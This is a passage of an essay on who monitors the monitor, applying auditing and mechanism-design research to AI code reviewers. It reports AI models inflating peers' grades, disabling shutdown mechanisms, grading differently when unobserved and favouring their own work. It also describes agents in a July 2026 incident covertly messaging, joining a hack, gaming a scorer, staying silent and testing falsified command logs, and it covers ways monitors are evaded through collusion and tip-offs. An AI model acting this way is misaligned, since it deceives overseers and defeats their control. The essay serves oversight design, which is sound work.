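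The programme had both of the weaknesses described so far. Each firm paid its own reviewer, and there were only five large firms by 2001, so a large firm that reviewed another could expect one of the same few rivals to review it later. The unbroken record of passes could mean that the firms went easy on each other, or that all five had sound quality controls. The clean report on Andersen doesn't show which, because even an honest reviewer can miss a bad audit when the review samples only a small share of a firm's work.

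Clients' responses suggest that the reviews contained real information. Hilary and Lennox, in *The Credibility of Self-Regulation* (2005), found that firms gained clients after clean reviews and lost them after critical ones. No large firm failed its review, so the evidence about critical reviews comes mostly from smaller firms. These had many more possible reviewers and so were less likely to face the same one again. The evidence therefore fits the idea that whether parties trade leniency depends on how often they expect to meet.

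*Auditing the Auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) found no such response among clients to the new board's inspection reports. The inspections are not necessarily worse, since the board gives firms no overall grade and keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. An outside check can make monitors more independent but leave the public knowing less about the results.

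### Protecting a colleague without any reward

Even if a principal removed every payment, favour and threat, a monitor could still be biased towards the worker. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (2022), a survey of systems in which people evaluate one another, reports that nepotism is common in practice. Most theoretical models ignore it because they assume that participants care only about their own chance of winning a prize. In such a model, people have no motive to lie if they can't affect their own results, but in practice someone may still lie to help a friend win.

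AI models can also favour a colleague in this way. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave eight models tasks in which an accurate result would lead to another model's shutdown. In one task, the model compared 20 of a peer's answers with a benchmark, and the peer would be shut down if it scored below a set threshold. In another, the model had to grade a year of financial results that showed steady losses. The company's guidelines required the lowest grade, which would also lead to a shutdown. The model could save its peer by inflating the score or grade.

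Potter and colleagues found that models protected their peers without being told to. The models learned about a peer from company files or from a stored memory of working with it, which summarised the relationship as a trust score out of 10. They protected cooperative peers (scored 9.5) most strongly, but also protected neutral (5.2) and uncooperative ones (2.1).

The published rates reach 99%, but they also cover more drastic behaviour, such as switching off the shutdown mechanism, so they do not measure how often models inflated scores. An operator should not use the 99% figure to decide how far to trust a reviewer's grades.

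Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, describes some of the models' written reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash weighed accurate scoring against protecting its partner. Gemini 3 Pro invented elaborate technical justifications for marking wrong answers as right and noted that this would lift the peer above the threshold. Inventing them took more work than marking the answers wrong, so Gemini 3 Pro was not shirking. An operator who lacked the correct answers might not be able to detect the false marks by reading the justifications.

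In some cases, models graded accurately when they believed people were watching but adjusted the scores when they thought nobody was, so a test could overstate their honesty.

Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, often refused the task openly, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the peer deserved an appeal. An open refusal leaves the bank without a review, but at least the bank knows it has none. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Rundong Yang reports a separate experiment on four models. Some strategically overrode the shutdown decision, some refused on ethical grounds and some complied fully, so operators cannot assume that every model has this bias.

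The experiments themselves may have prompted the behaviour. According to Kahn, Google DeepMind researchers found that models almost stopped trying to prevent their own shutdown when prompts did not stress the importance of the assigned goal. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. But her team's scenarios still made the relationship and the threat of shutdown easy to notice, which ordinary review tasks seldom do.

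### What the replication changed

Other researchers repeated the experiments on five of the models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, task and type of peer. They too found that the models favoured peers in their evaluations, and favoured trusted peers more. They concluded that their sample could confirm the direction of the effect but not its size.

Across all the kinds of behaviour they tested, their rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, but some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues had already found that rerunning Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up gave different results from those they had published. Google may have changed the model between runs, so an operator would have to measure this bias again from time to time, even without switching models.

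The replication also tested whether models would protect people in the same way, which Song had told Kahn was still an open question. The researchers replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, and kept the relationship history the same. Across the four models they tested, protection of the human did not differ significantly from protection of the AI.

This counts against the idea that the models are loyal to other AI systems in particular. A reluctance to harm any colleague would explain the result better. That reluctance may come from safety training, if models learn to avoid harm and apply the lesson too widely. Potter and colleagues list this among several possible explanations, along with role-playing and imitation of patterns in the training data, but nobody has yet shown which is right.

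The human comparison means that a biased AI reviewer could be as lenient with the bank's programmers as with its coding agents. The bank could try hiding the consequences of a low score and the history of past work from the reviewer, since reviewers in the experiments had both. That would be simple if the reviewer sees only a code change, but hard if it has long worked in a team that shares files and memories.

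### Models that judge their own work

A model may also favour its own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) compared how models judge the same work when it appears in different positions in a conversation. A model wrote a patch (a small change to a program) for a real software problem and then rated whether the patch was correct, either in the same reply or in its next one. For comparison, the model also rated the patch in a new conversation, where the patch appeared in the user's message.

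The researchers ran each program's tests to find out which patches worked. To measure how well the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones, they calculated the chance that a randomly chosen working patch scored higher than a randomly chosen faulty one.

| Where the patch appeared | Chance that the working patch scored higher |
|---|---|
| New conversation | 99% |
| The model's previous reply | 92% |
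| The same reply as the rating | 89% |

Ratings of faulty patches rose more than ratings of working ones, so an operator could not correct for the model's leniency by subtracting a fixed amount from every rating.

Telling a model that it had written a patch had little effect on its risk ratings. When the patch appeared in a user's message, average ratings typically stayed within half a point out of 10, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. In many cases, the bias shrank or disappeared when the researchers put another model's patch where the model's own reply would normally go. The patch's position and real origin both mattered, which suggests that the model in some way recognises its own work.

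The bias can affect safety decisions. In one set of tasks, hidden instructions in a program's comments led models to write insecure code. One monitor was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it was presented as the monitor's own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when it had leaked the document itself. The opposite reversal, from low risk in a new conversation to high risk for its own action, was five to ten times less common.

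Giving a model more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias, so the bias does not seem to be a way of saving effort. Khullar and colleagues point out that the result looks like collusion between a worker and a monitor, although the models they tested were very unlikely to be scheming. If a monitor passes its own model's bad work, that is therefore weak evidence of a plan to deceive.

The bank's reviewer avoids most of this problem if it reads each change in a separate conversation, even when it runs on the same model as the writer. The problem remains when the writer checks its own change before ending its session, but operators have a reason to choose this arrangement because reusing text the software has already processed makes the review cheaper. A separate conversation is easy to set up, though it does not remove correlated errors, because two copies of a model can make the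 same mistakes even in different conversations.

An operator could easily miss the bias, because developers often test monitors on a fixed set of examples that other models or people wrote. In the patch experiment, a monitor tested that way separated good patches from bad ones 99% of the time, but it did worse on patches it had just written. The experiments used short, simple tasks, so the size of the bias in long working sessions is unknown.

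### Agents that did not report one another

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and that about 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the agents recognised the attack as outside their task. They joined partly because they expected it to help the group cheat on the test, and partly out of "a general inclination to help their 'peers'".

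The newsletter Platformer reports that METR's automated search of the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting humans to hacking. According to a commentator's post, *How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal*, none of the agents did.

Reporting one another was not part of the agents' job, since they were not monitors and OpenAI meant to keep them apart. Many also had a stake in staying silent, because their own tasks were impossible to complete honestly and a general way of fooling the automatic scorer would have helped them too. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. It is therefore unclear how much of the silence came from shared interest and how much from partiality. But the incident shows that an operator cannot count on agents to volunteer reports about their peers, even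 when the agents recognise that something is wrong.

Agents can behave very differently when the test gives them someone to report to. In the small teams that Wu and colleagues tested, the leading models almost always reported misconduct. Among the weaker models, Kimi K3.1 Pro reported it in 98% of tests and gpt-oss-120b in 38%. But each test had only one misbehaving teammate. Most of the agents in the July incident also ran on an unreleased OpenAI model that Wu and colleagues did not test, so the models as well as the circumstances may explain the difference.

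In its own investigation, METR used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, which were too long for people to read. About 5% of the agents in the incident had run on the same model. METR found that the reviewing agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and it worried that their summaries were too charitable.

In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description. The reviewer's summary did not make clear that the submission was malicious and deceptive. METR saw no sign that the reviewer was lying, so the omission may have come from honest bias. A second reviewer of the same episode said the first might have overstated the problem, since the other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

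## Who monitors the monitor

METR's two AI reviewers disagreed about the same episode. A third reviewer could have compared their summaries, but someone would then have had to check that reviewer too. In his Nobel lecture, Hurwicz describes two ancient views of this problem. Juvenal thought guards were no more trustworthy than the people they guarded. Glaucon, a character in Plato's *Republic*, calls it absurd that a guardian should need a guard.

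### The regress argument

Juvenal's view leads to this argument:

1. Any monitor may shirk.
2. A monitor does its work only if someone watches it.
3. The number of watchers is finite.
4. So at least one monitor has no watcher, and that monitor shirks.

The shirking then spreads down the chain. Suppose the bank appoints a supervisor to check the reviewer and an auditor to check the supervisor. Nobody checks the auditor, so the auditor stops working. The supervisor then has nothing to fear and stops too, followed by the reviewer and finally the writer. If the argument is right, three levels of monitoring protect the bank no better than none.

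Hurwicz considers letting each guardian watch several others, but notes that their capacity may run out. Sampling reduces this problem. In the inspection game, the writer stopped shirking once the reviewer committed to reading slightly more than 20% of changes. If the same payoffs apply at every level, then out of 1,000 changes the reviewer has to read just over 200, the supervisor has to reread just over 40 of those, and the auditor just over eight of those, which the bank's owner could probably do personally. These figures hold only if rereading always exposes a skipped review, which is more likely when there are faults to find.

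### A monitor who keeps what is left

A team's owner has a reason to monitor it well. The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that a team needs a monitor who pays the other members and keeps whatever is left. This monitor, called the residual claimant, loses their own money by shirking, so they may work even if nobody watches them.

Suppose eight partners equally share the income of a firm that reviews code. A careful check costs the partner who makes it 1 and adds 4 to the firm's income. That partner's share of the 4 is only 0.5, so nobody checks and nobody gains anything. If each partner made one check, each would gain 3 (32/8 − 1). Now suppose one partner pays the other seven fixed wages and keeps the rest of the income. This partner keeps the full 4 from each check they make, which still costs them 1, so checking is worthwhile.

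The seven on fixed wages no longer gain anything by checking, so the owner has to make sure they work. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* explains that paying people for the right amount of effort is simple if the owner knows exactly who does what. The bank's owner bears the losses from faulty software and so has a reason to check the work, but may not be able to read code.

An AI reviewer cannot own a firm, but the company that sells it could promise to pay for the faults the reviewer misses. The company would then have a good reason to measure how carefully its reviewer reads, but also a reason to dispute who was responsible for each failure.

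### Teams that share everything they produce

*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) showed that, under fairly general conditions, no way of sharing the eight partners' income would make them all check. Member *i* of the team chooses an effort *a<sub>i</sub>*, which costs that member *v<sub>i</sub>*(*a<sub>i</sub>*). Nobody can see the others' efforts, so pay can depend only on the team's total output, *x*. Member *i* receives *s<sub>i</sub>*(*x*), and the shares always add up to *x*. The best efforts for the team as a whole maximise *x* − Σ*v<sub>i</sub>*(*a<sub>i</sub>*). If these efforts are all above zero, no way of sharing the output makes them an equilibrium.

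The partners' firm shows why. If income is 4 short, nobody knows who skipped a check, so deterring everyone from skipping means cutting each partner's pay by at least 1, the amount skipping saves. For eight partners, the cuts total at least 8, but the firm has only 4 less to pay out. However the partners divide the income, at least one of them gains by skipping.

Three partners could manage, because a total cut of 3 is less than 4. But even two fail when they can vary their effort by small amounts. At the best level of effort, the last bit adds only as much value to the firm as the partner would gain by skipping it. So a partner who slacks off enough to lose the firm one cent saves about one cent's worth of effort. Deterring both partners takes a total pay cut of about two cents, but the firm has lost only one. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives a proof that also covers pay rules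 with sudden jumps, such as a bonus for reaching a target.

Holmstrom's remedy is for the partners to stop dividing all the income among themselves. Suppose an outsider owns the firm and pays each partner 3 if income reaches 32, and nothing otherwise. If the others check, a partner who skips a check saves 1 but loses 3, so each partner checks too. The outsider keeps 8 and does not have to watch anybody. But a partner who expects someone else to skip has no reason to check, because the bonus would be lost anyway. So it is also an equilibrium for nobody to check.

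The outsider also has a reason to cheat, as Eswaran and Kotwal (1984) pointed out in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*. If one partner skips a check, the firm earns 28, and the outsider pays nobody and keeps all 28 instead of 8. The outsider could therefore secretly offer one partner 5 to skip. That partner would lose the bonus of 3 but gain 5 and save 1 in effort, while the other seven would work for nothing. Someone then has to watch the outsider, and the regress returns. Eswaran and Kotwal suggest that this is why firms use such schemes less often than active monitoring, even though the schemes save the cost of supervision.

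Paying out all the income can still prevent shirking if the partners dislike risk. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, analyses a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member when output is low. For example, if one of eight partners skips a check and income falls to 28, they could draw lots and give it all to the winner. Average pay would fall only from 4 to 3.5, which would not deter a partner who cares only about the average, but the seven in eight chance of earning nothing might deter a cautious one. Rasmusen found that this contract works in more cases than any other that pays out all the income.

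Training AI agents avoids part of this problem because rewards in training are only numbers, so a developer can withhold them from a whole team without anyone keeping what was withheld. But the developer can learn little about each agent from a reward for the whole team. If each of eight agents makes an honest mistake on 5% of its checks, the team falls short about a third of the time even when nobody shirks.

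### Machines, honest officials and voters

Hurwicz argues that enforcement doesn't always require another guard. Some car parks have devices that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. Some tribes in what is now Washington state left offenders on an island without a boat, too far from shore to swim. Hurwicz considers such mechanical enforcement perhaps the least important of his answers to the question of who monitors the monitor.

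The question of who monitors the monitor may matter more for software. *FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a logic program to check AI agents. In its example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with a hotel stay that starts the day the flight arrives. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay from 15 March. A language model works out which facts matter and turns the user's requirements into formal rules. The logic program then finds that the $750 total is within budget but the hotel stay starts a day too early, so it rejects the booking.

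The logic program does not use the agent's explanations, so an agent cannot use them to change its output. But a language model still writes the rules and supplies any facts that ordinary software cannot read from the record. If the model records a log as clean without opening it, the program may reach the wrong verdict even though it applies the rules correctly. Zhou and colleagues report that their method was on average 16.6% more accurate than ordinary AI judges. However, they counted a verdict as correct if it matched the majority vote of three leading AI models, which may make the same errors.

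Hurwicz's next answer relies on people whose ethical standards rule out corrupt behaviour. He calls them "intervenors" and thinks they exist, for example among judges, though they are perhaps rare. They also need the means to discourage misconduct by others, such as power, money or public respect. The evidence on honest employees and over-diligent inspectors supports him, since it shows that some people work without being watched. Finding these people and giving them the job is harder than showing that they exist.

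Self-interest can sometimes lead officials to expose corruption, too. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a percentage up to their supervisors, who passed a percentage on to theirs. Higher judicial officials then set up a sting operation that led to arrests. These officials were not elected, but they gained more by exposing the bribery than by joining in, because the operation advanced their careers and protected them from blame.

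People at the top are harder to deter. In a lecture in honour of Hurwicz, the economist Roger Myerson (2009) argued that only the promise of large future rewards can keep high officials from abusing their power. Suppose an official could gain 50 by taking a bribe, with a 10% chance of being caught and losing the job. Honesty is then the better choice only if the job is worth more than 500 to the official. If the chance of being caught is 5%, the job has to be worth more than 1,000. A leader who has promised that much may be tempted to break the promise, so it deters abuse only if officials can trust the leader to keep it.

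In a democracy, voters can remove officials who fail to control their subordinates. Hurwicz calls voters third-level guardians, above the supervisors and the guards. Voters have a reason to care, because the guards protect them. But a single voter has little effect on the result, and so may leave studying the evidence to others, as in the volunteer's dilemma. Similarly, the bank's customers can move their money elsewhere, but probably only after a fault has caused trouble.

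### Three guards in a circle

The regress argument depends on the assumption that watching runs in one direction. Hurwicz drops this assumption in an example with three guards. Guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. Guard 1 also watches guard 3, so every guard is watched. Hurwicz says this arrangement works if watching produces honest behaviour.

That condition may not hold. Suppose a guard loses 1 point by watching and 5 points if caught resting, and a guard who watches catches a resting guard half the time. If the chance that a guard is being watched is *q*, that guard loses 2.5*q* points on average by resting (5 × 0.5 × *q*). Watching is therefore worthwhile only if *q* is above 40%. In a large circle whose members do not know who is watching them, guards watch only if they expect more than 40% of the others to watch.

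This gives the circle two stable states. If everyone watches, a guard who rests saves 1 and loses 2.5 on average. If everyone rests, a guard who starts watching loses 1 and avoids no penalty, because nobody would have caught it resting. The guards prefer the second state because each is better off by 1, but it leaves the treasure unprotected.

In the circle of three, one lapse can spread to everyone. If guard 2 rests, no one is watching guard 1, who may rest too, which leaves guard 3 unwatched. Once guard 3 rests, guard 2 has no reason to start watching again.

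A heavier penalty makes this collapse less likely but cannot rule it out, because nobody is penalized if nobody checks. Raising the penalty from 5 to 50 lowers the threshold from 40% to 4%.

### How much outside checking is enough

An outside check can rule out the collapse because it does not depend on what the guards expect of one another. Suppose an outside inspector checks in place of the peer in a randomly chosen share *e* of cases and, like the peers, catches resting guards half the time. The chance that someone looks is then *e* + (1 − *e*)*q*, which is above 40% if *q* is above (0.4 − *e*)/(1 − *e*).

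| Looks replaced by an outside check | Share of other guards that must watch | Can everyone resting be stable? |
|---|---|---|
| None | More than 40% | Yes |
| 10% | More than 33% | Yes |
| 20% | More than 25% | Yes |
| 30% | More than 14% | Yes |
| More than 40% | None | No |

If outside checks replace more than 40% of peer checks, each guard does better by watching, even if all the others rest. That threshold falls to 20% if the inspector catches every resting guard, and to 4% with the ordinary inspector and the penalty of 50. Penalties that fail on their own can therefore make a small amount of outside checking much more effective.

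The inspector might also be able to cut back on checks later. Once all the guards are watching, they have reason to continue without outside checks, as long as each expects the others to do the same. Continuing to check indefinitely at a lower rate would be safer than stopping, because a larger share of the guards could then stop watching before the rest did too.

The guards' expectations might be hard to change in practice, and a guard who catches a colleague shirking might keep quiet. American accounting firms that reviewed one another faced both risks, and outside inspectors replaced them as reviewers in 2002. Inspectors can shirk too, so someone with a stake in the result still has to make sure the inspections happen.

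### Many diverse AI monitors

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that people could get trustworthy answers from AI systems without trusting any one of them. In Drexler's proposal, some systems suggest plans, competing systems look for flaws in them, and people choose among the plans. The obvious danger is that the systems will collude against the people.

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler restates the case and says that collusion is easier when the systems are few and similar, communicate freely, see one another's moves over many rounds, and can succeed even if some of them refuse to join. He recommends using many different systems with conflicting objectives, narrow channels between them, no memory of earlier rounds, and an arrangement in which one dissenter can make collusion fail.

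How well a group of AI critics catches deception depends on how different the systems are. Suppose each of 20 critics has a 10% chance of exposing a deceptive plan. If they act independently, the chance that at least one exposes it is 88%. If the 20 are copies of two models, and all copies of a model act alike, the chance falls to 19%. Letting any single critic stop a plan also blocks some sound plans. If each critic independently objects to 2% of sound plans by mistake, 20 critics will block about a third of them.

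Critics of the proposal reply that systems much more capable than people would find a way to cooperate if they all gained by it, and that each could predict that the others would reason the same way. Drexler calls claims that collusion is inevitable "ill-founded". The critics' objection is more convincing for a few similar systems that can model one another closely than for a large, varied group, but nobody has tested either case with systems that capable.

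The July 2026 incident gives some evidence about current systems. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, report that the supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. After a repair erased their first message board, they set up another. Like a guard in the circle, one agent took its cue from the others, justifying its hacking of an outside system with the reasoning "task impossible. Peers doing it. We should continue."

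Once these similar agents could communicate, the conditions were close to those that Drexler says make collusion easier, so the incident does not refute him. It does show that an operator can wrongly believe that the channels between agents are closed.

### A monitor with no stake in the outcome

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors proposed a monitor designed to have no reason to collude or shirk. This "Scientist AI" would predict what will happen without trying to bring anything about. It could estimate the harm an agent's action might cause, and other software would block the action if the risk was too high. The researchers were unsure whether this could guarantee safety, especially if the agent hid its goals.

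*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how training could produce such a monitor. The training data separate what people claim from what is true. If the bank's writer says a change is safe, the data record only that the writer said so, and the Predictor has to estimate whether the change is safe. Training never rewards a prediction for what happens when someone acts on it. The method also forbids developers from choosing between versions of the Predictor by how well things turned out when people used them.

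A monitor like this would gain nothing from a bribe or a returned favour. It should also avoid false all-clears. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one of 16 logs has been altered, and the Predictor has seen four of them, all clean. It should then put the chance of an altered log at 43%, which is too high to count as an all-clear.

The safety argument puts an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

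chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with any given training score, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small but do not measure them. They expect *R* to be small because serious harm would usually require many coordinated errors. For example, thirty independent safety judgements, each with an even chance of being wrong, would all be wrong about one time in a billion.

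One honest mistake could let the bank's faulty change through, and the argument explicitly excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation. The argument also covers only a single Predictor. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the result would hold for several interacting Predictors, so the result cannot yet support a system like Drexler's.

The two proposals have different weaknesses:

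| Problem | Many diverse AI systems | One Predictor with no stake |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor trades favours with the worker | One dissenter can expose them | The Predictor gains nothing from a favour |
| Nobody reads the file | More monitors may each leave it to the others | The software that gathers evidence may stop too early |
| The monitor has the same blind spots as the worker | Less likely if the systems really differ | Possible if both learned from similar data |

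### When monitors fail alike

The last problem is that models from different companies often make the same mistakes, which would be true even if nobody colluded or shirked. Goel and colleagues warn that people may rely more on AI oversight as models improve, because the models' mistakes become harder to find. People would then be relying more on AI oversight while the models' mistakes were becoming more similar.

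This objection weakens Drexler's proposal more than Bengio's, because Drexler's depends on differences between the systems. But a Predictor can also share a worker's blind spots, and Lu and Bengio recommend supplementing it with "heterogeneous and partially independent controls". These include ordinary software that enforces permissions, and a separate monitor that receives a copy of the agent's actions through a one-way channel. This monitor never queries the agent, changes its inputs or writes to storage the agent can reach, so the agent has less chance of noticing it and behaving differently. It also receives the agent's network activity, which may help when the record of commands is false. About 7% of the agents examined after the July incident had tested, on a small scale, a way to make that record show a command they had not run.

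The most independent control may be a simple automatic test in which the bank tries to withdraw $200 from an account holding $100. The test shares no training with the writer or the reviewer, and it would fail if the line that prevents overdrafts were missing. But somebody has to think of writing the test, and it would catch only the fault it was written to find.

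## Testing monitors with secretly planted errors

The bank could delete the overdraft check on purpose, send the altered code to the reviewer and see whether the reviewer notices. A fault that the principal secretly inserts to test a monitor is called a planted error. Because the bank already knows the code is faulty, it can reward or penalise the reviewer without hiring a second reviewer to watch the first.

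The economist David Rahman worked out when tests with secretly planted errors are enough to motivate monitors. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) proposes a contract that gives monitors a reason to check even when checking takes effort and only they see the result.

### Ann, Bob and the till

In a 2009 draft of the same article, Rahman gives the example of Ann, who owns a restaurant and hires Bob to check that the money in the till matches the night's bills. On some nights, Ann secretly takes money from the till before Bob checks it. On those nights she pays him only if he reports a mismatch, and on all other nights she pays him only if he reports none. Bob doesn't know which nights are which, so he has to count the money to be sure of his wage. Ann doesn't have to watch him, because she knows what he should find.

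Ann has to compare each report with what she did that night. Suppose she takes money on 10% of nights but checks only whether about 10% of Bob's reports mention a mismatch. Bob could then stop counting and report a mismatch on one night in ten, chosen at random. His totals would look right, but he would report only about a tenth of the real mismatches.

### Robinson and Friday

Rahman's fuller example has a worker, Friday, who can work or shirk, and a monitor, Robinson, who can monitor or rest. Friday loses 1 point if he works, and Robinson loses 1 point if he monitors. Robinson sees what Friday did if he monitors and learns nothing if he rests. The principal can't see what either of them does.

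The principal secretly tells Friday to work with probability *m* and to shirk otherwise. When the principal has asked Robinson to monitor, Robinson's pay depends on his report and on Friday's secret instruction:

| Friday's instruction | Robinson reports "working" | Robinson reports "shirking" |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1/*m* | 0 |
| Shirk | 0 | 1/(1 − *m*) |

If Robinson monitors and reports honestly, he receives 2 on average (*m* × 1/*m* + (1 − *m*) × 1/(1 − *m*)), which leaves 1 after the cost of monitoring. If he rests and always reports "working", he receives *m* × 1/*m*, which is also 1. He earns the same if he always reports "shirking" or if he guesses. Honest monitoring and blind reporting therefore pay equally, but slightly higher payments make honest monitoring pay more. If the principal raises every payment by 10%, honest monitoring earns 1.2 and a blind report earns 1.1.

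Friday also needs a reason to work. Suppose the principal asks Robinson to monitor with probability *q*. Friday receives 1/*q* if he was told to work and Robinson, asked to monitor, reports "working". If Friday works when told to, his payment averages 1, which just covers his effort, and again a slightly higher payment makes working the better choice. If *m* is 99% and *q* is 1%, Friday works while Robinson rests about 98% of the time.

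### The theorem

Rahman calls such arrangements secret contracts. He proves that they can achieve what the principal wants, whatever the people involved prefer, when each way of departing from the desired behaviour would change the pattern of reports in at least one situation the principal could create. Different departures can show up in different situations, so no single test has to expose every kind of cheating.

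Under this condition, the principal can get as close as it likes to the desired outcome, but in examples like Robinson's the principal can't achieve it exactly. If Friday always worked, Robinson would know the right report without looking. Friday must therefore sometimes shirk, and as shirking becomes rarer, the reward for reporting it has to grow without limit. The bank is better off than Robinson's principal because it can put the missing line back before releasing the software, so a planted fault takes only some of its time.

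The theorem also counters the argument that every monitor needs another monitor. "Heuristically, nobody needs to monitor the monitor," Rahman writes. If Robinson departs from his monitoring instructions in a way that would change his reports in some situation, the principal can discourage this through Robinson's pay. If the departure would never change his reports, his method still exposes Friday's shirking, and the principal loses nothing. The same reasoning applies if Robinson then departs from the new method, and the chain of departures must end because he has a finite number of options.

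The monitor must still be able to tell real work from an imitation. In another of Rahman's examples, Friday can also play solitaire, which looks like work to Robinson and is never worse for Friday than working, so no contract can get Friday to work. The bank would have the same problem with a writer whose careless code looked careful to every reviewer.

In practice, testing monitors with planted errors works only if the principal knows the right answer and can pay large rewards. The worker must also not tip off the monitor, and the monitor must not recognise the tests.

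### Faults the bank did not plant

The bank knows the right verdict on the faults it plants, but a change it leaves alone may contain a real fault. Under Robinson's pay table, a reviewer would earn nothing for reporting that fault, but should report it anyway because the reviewer can't tell a real fault from a planted one.

Suppose the bank plants faults in 1% of changes, and the writer makes honest mistakes in 4% of the rest. When the reviewer finds a fault, there is a 20% chance that the bank planted it. Reporting it therefore earns the reviewer about 20 points on average, while approving it earns less than 1. The bank has to raise all payments by just over 4% to make up for the real faults that earn the reviewer nothing. In the inspection game, the reviewer had no reason to read the work of a writer that made only honest mistakes. Planted errors give the reviewer a reason, which a reward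 for real catches could not.

A more serious problem is that the bank can plant only the kinds of fault it thinks of. If it always removes a withdrawal limit, the reviewer can learn to look for missing limits and ignore everything else. Rahman's answer to the regress doesn't cover this case, because it counts a departure as harmless only if nothing the worker could do would expose it, while the bank's tests include only a small part of what a writer might get wrong.

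Reintroducing old faults that earlier reviewers missed would make the tests more varied and realistic, but they would still leave out the kinds of fault that nobody has found.

### Paying for rare catches

As planted faults become rarer, the reviewer's average pay stays at 2 points per check, but more of it depends on luck:

| Share of changes with a planted fault | Pay for a correct approval | Pay for catching a planted fault | Chance that 100 changes contain none |
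|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 | Almost 0% |
| 10% | 1.11 | 10 | 0.003% |
| 1% | 1.01 | 100 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 1.001 | 1,000 | 90% |

If 1% of changes contain a planted fault, a reviewer that reads 100 changes carefully earns an average of 101 points for effort worth 100, but it has a 37% chance of meeting no planted fault. Few people would accept such a job without savings to live on, and an AI model may learn slowly from such a rare reward.

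Fines can replace the large reward. The bank could pay slightly more than 1 point for every check, deduct 100 for each planted fault the reviewer misses and deduct 1.01 for each false alarm. A reviewer that made no mistakes would never pay a fine, and the bank's costs would fall by about half, but this works only if the reviewer has 100 points to lose.

Truebit, a system for outsourcing computations from the Ethereum blockchain, uses both large rewards and deposits. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) describes how Truebit avoids the verifier's dilemma by rewarding verifiers for finding errors and making sure some errors exist.

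A computer called the solver prepares a correct and an incorrect answer to each task and commits to both by publishing a coded fingerprint of each. A random draw then decides which answer it must submit, and on average one task in a thousand gets the incorrect one. Verifiers can't predict these "forced errors", because the draw combines a number from the next Ethereum block with a secret number that the solver chose earlier. A verifier that challenges a forced error wins a jackpot, and the customer still gets the correct answer, because the solver then has to reveal it.

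If a fair price for one check is $1, the jackpot has to be at least $1,000. No jackpot may exceed a third of the fund that pays for it, so the fund needs at least $3,000. Larger computations need larger jackpots, which limits what Truebit can verify. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that customers would pay a verification tax of five to 50 times the cost of the task. The tax is that high partly because verifiers, like the bank's reviewer, may want extra pay for such irregular income.

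*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes replacing forced errors and jackpots with several solvers for each task, who would dispute the result if their answers differed. Each solver would have to submit an answer, so none could stay silent as a lazy verifier can. This avoids relying on rare rewards, but the whole computation has to be repeated. The method suits tasks with one exact answer better than code review.

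### Tip-offs and secret pay

Friday could ruin the principal's scheme by revealing his instruction to Robinson. Robinson would then collect his 2 points without monitoring. Rahman calls this vulnerability to collusion a notable weakness of secret contracts.

He suggests a change that makes Friday's tips hard to believe. The principal pays Friday 1/*q* when Friday is told to shirk and Robinson, asked to monitor, wrongly reports "working". Friday now gains by misleading Robinson, so Robinson has a reason to look for himself. But if *m* is 99% and *q* is 10%, an honest tip about planted shirking earns Robinson 100, while a misleading one earns Friday only 10. If Robinson could credibly promise Friday a share of his reward, both would profit from honest tips.

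Truebit's solvers could also leak secrets to verifiers, since they learn of a forced error before the verifiers decide whether to challenge. Two rules limit the damage. Each extra verifier who challenges the same forced error halves what every challenger receives, so two get half the jackpot each and ten get 1/512 each. This makes a widely shared tip almost worthless. A verifier who challenges a correct answer loses half of its deposit to the solver, which gives solvers a reason to spread false tips. Even so, Teutsch and Reitwießner call the attraction of forced errors Truebit's "Achilles' heel".

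The bank can hide planted faults from the writer by adding them after the writer has finished. But the writer could still send the reviewer a copy of the original change, and the reviewer could then find the planted fault by comparing the two versions. The bank therefore has to control what the writer can send to the reviewer.

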